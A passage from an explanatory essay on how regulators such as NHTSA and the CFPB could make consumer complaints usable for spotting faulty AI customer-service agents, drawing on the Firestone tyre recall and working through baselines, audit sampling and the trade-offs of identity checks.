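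Drivers had therefore correctly reported that their cars stalled, without needing to know why. The regulator failed to connect their reports with the other evidence, and the company withheld information that would have made the connection obvious. Complaints about a faulty AI agent could be scattered in the same way, with one filed as a late refund, another as a misleading price and a third as poor service.

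Complaints helped bring about a recall of Firestone tyres in 2000. NHTSA told Congress that September that it had received 46 reports about the tyres over nine years and had thought these too few to justify an investigation, because any tyre can fail. In February 2000 a Houston television station, KHOU, broadcast a story about fatal crashes, and the publicity brought in more reports. By 2 May, when NHTSA opened a formal investigation, it knew of 90 complaints, including reports of 33 crashes and four deaths.

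NHTSA then demanded information from Firestone and Ford, whose Explorer used many of the tyres. By August NHTSA had 193 complaints and suggested a recall, and on 9 August Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres. As with *Shy Girl*, customers' complaints had little effect until journalists publicised them. But NHTSA also had legal powers to demand evidence, failed tyres that engineers could examine, and deaths that made the problem urgent. Most harm from a support bot is much smaller and leaves evidence only in the firm's records.

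### What would make AI complaints usable

An overseer could use AI complaints much better if the register met five requirements, each of which has a cost.

| Requirement | What it would make possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A category for suspected AI use | Counting AI complaints by firm and over time | Prompts some customers to suspect AI who otherwise wouldn't |
| A baseline rate | Comparing firms of different sizes | Firms have to report how many enquiries they handle |
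| Attached evidence | Checking what the firm told the customer | More work for customers, and a risk to their privacy |
| Power to demand company records | Establishing whether AI was involved | Staff time, and possible disputes over confidential records |
| Protection against fabricated complaints | Keeping false complaints out of the counts | Deters some genuine complaints |

The category would be easy to add, but the customer's suspicion is weak evidence, as the invented complaint figures at the start illustrate. Asking the firm as well would be better. The CFPB already makes companies choose a category for each response, so it could also ask them whether AI wrote or drafted any message to the customer. This would cover complaints from people who never suspected AI. Some firms would lie, so the regulator would have to check some of the answers.

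The baseline matters because large firms get more complaints. Suppose one bank receives 300 complaints about 10 million support chats and another receives 60 about 500,000. The second bank has fewer complaints but four times the rate, with 12 per 100,000 chats compared with three. The regulator would still have to compare similar enquiries, since a bank that handles harder cases will usually get more complaints per chat.

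A random check could measure how accurate customers' suspicions are. Suppose a regulator randomly picks 500 complaints about customer service, whether or not they mention AI, and demands the firms' records. The records show that AI wrote the replies in 200 cases, and 40 of those customers had blamed AI. Of the 300 customers who had dealt with people, 30 had also blamed AI. Among complainants, the hit rate would be 20%, the false alarm rate 10% and the precision 57% (40 of 70). If each case took two hours, the check would take one employee about six months, which seems a reasonable amount of work to learn how far to trust the rest of the register.

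Customers can attach evidence most easily when they complain about a written chat. Gong could submit the messages that promised no extra fees, but a customer who spoke to a voice bot usually has no recording. Requiring a transcript would shut out many people with genuine complaints about phone calls, so a register should accept complaints without evidence and ask for the date and time, which the firm can use to find the conversation.

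The CFPB's recent changes show how hard it is to keep out fabricated complaints. People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile number. They must also attest that their information is true and that they have already taken their dispute to a credit reporting agency, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. Experts quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* warn that the extra steps will deter legitimate complaints.

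Suppose a register receives 1,000 genuine complaints and 1,000 fabricated ones, and that identity checks stop 90% of the fabricated ones but put off 20% of the genuine complainants. The genuine share rises from 50% to 89%, but 200 people with real problems are no longer heard. This could be worth it if the regulator only wants to compare firms and the checks put off customers of every firm equally, but it is much harder to justify if a complaint is also the customer's best chance of a refund.

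A regulator can avoid part of this trade-off by letting everyone complain and applying the strict checks only to the complaints it counts. It could also keep unverified suspicions of AI out of the public figures. But it should publish how many cases it checked and what it found, or outsiders couldn't tell whether it was overlooking a pattern, as NHTSA did.
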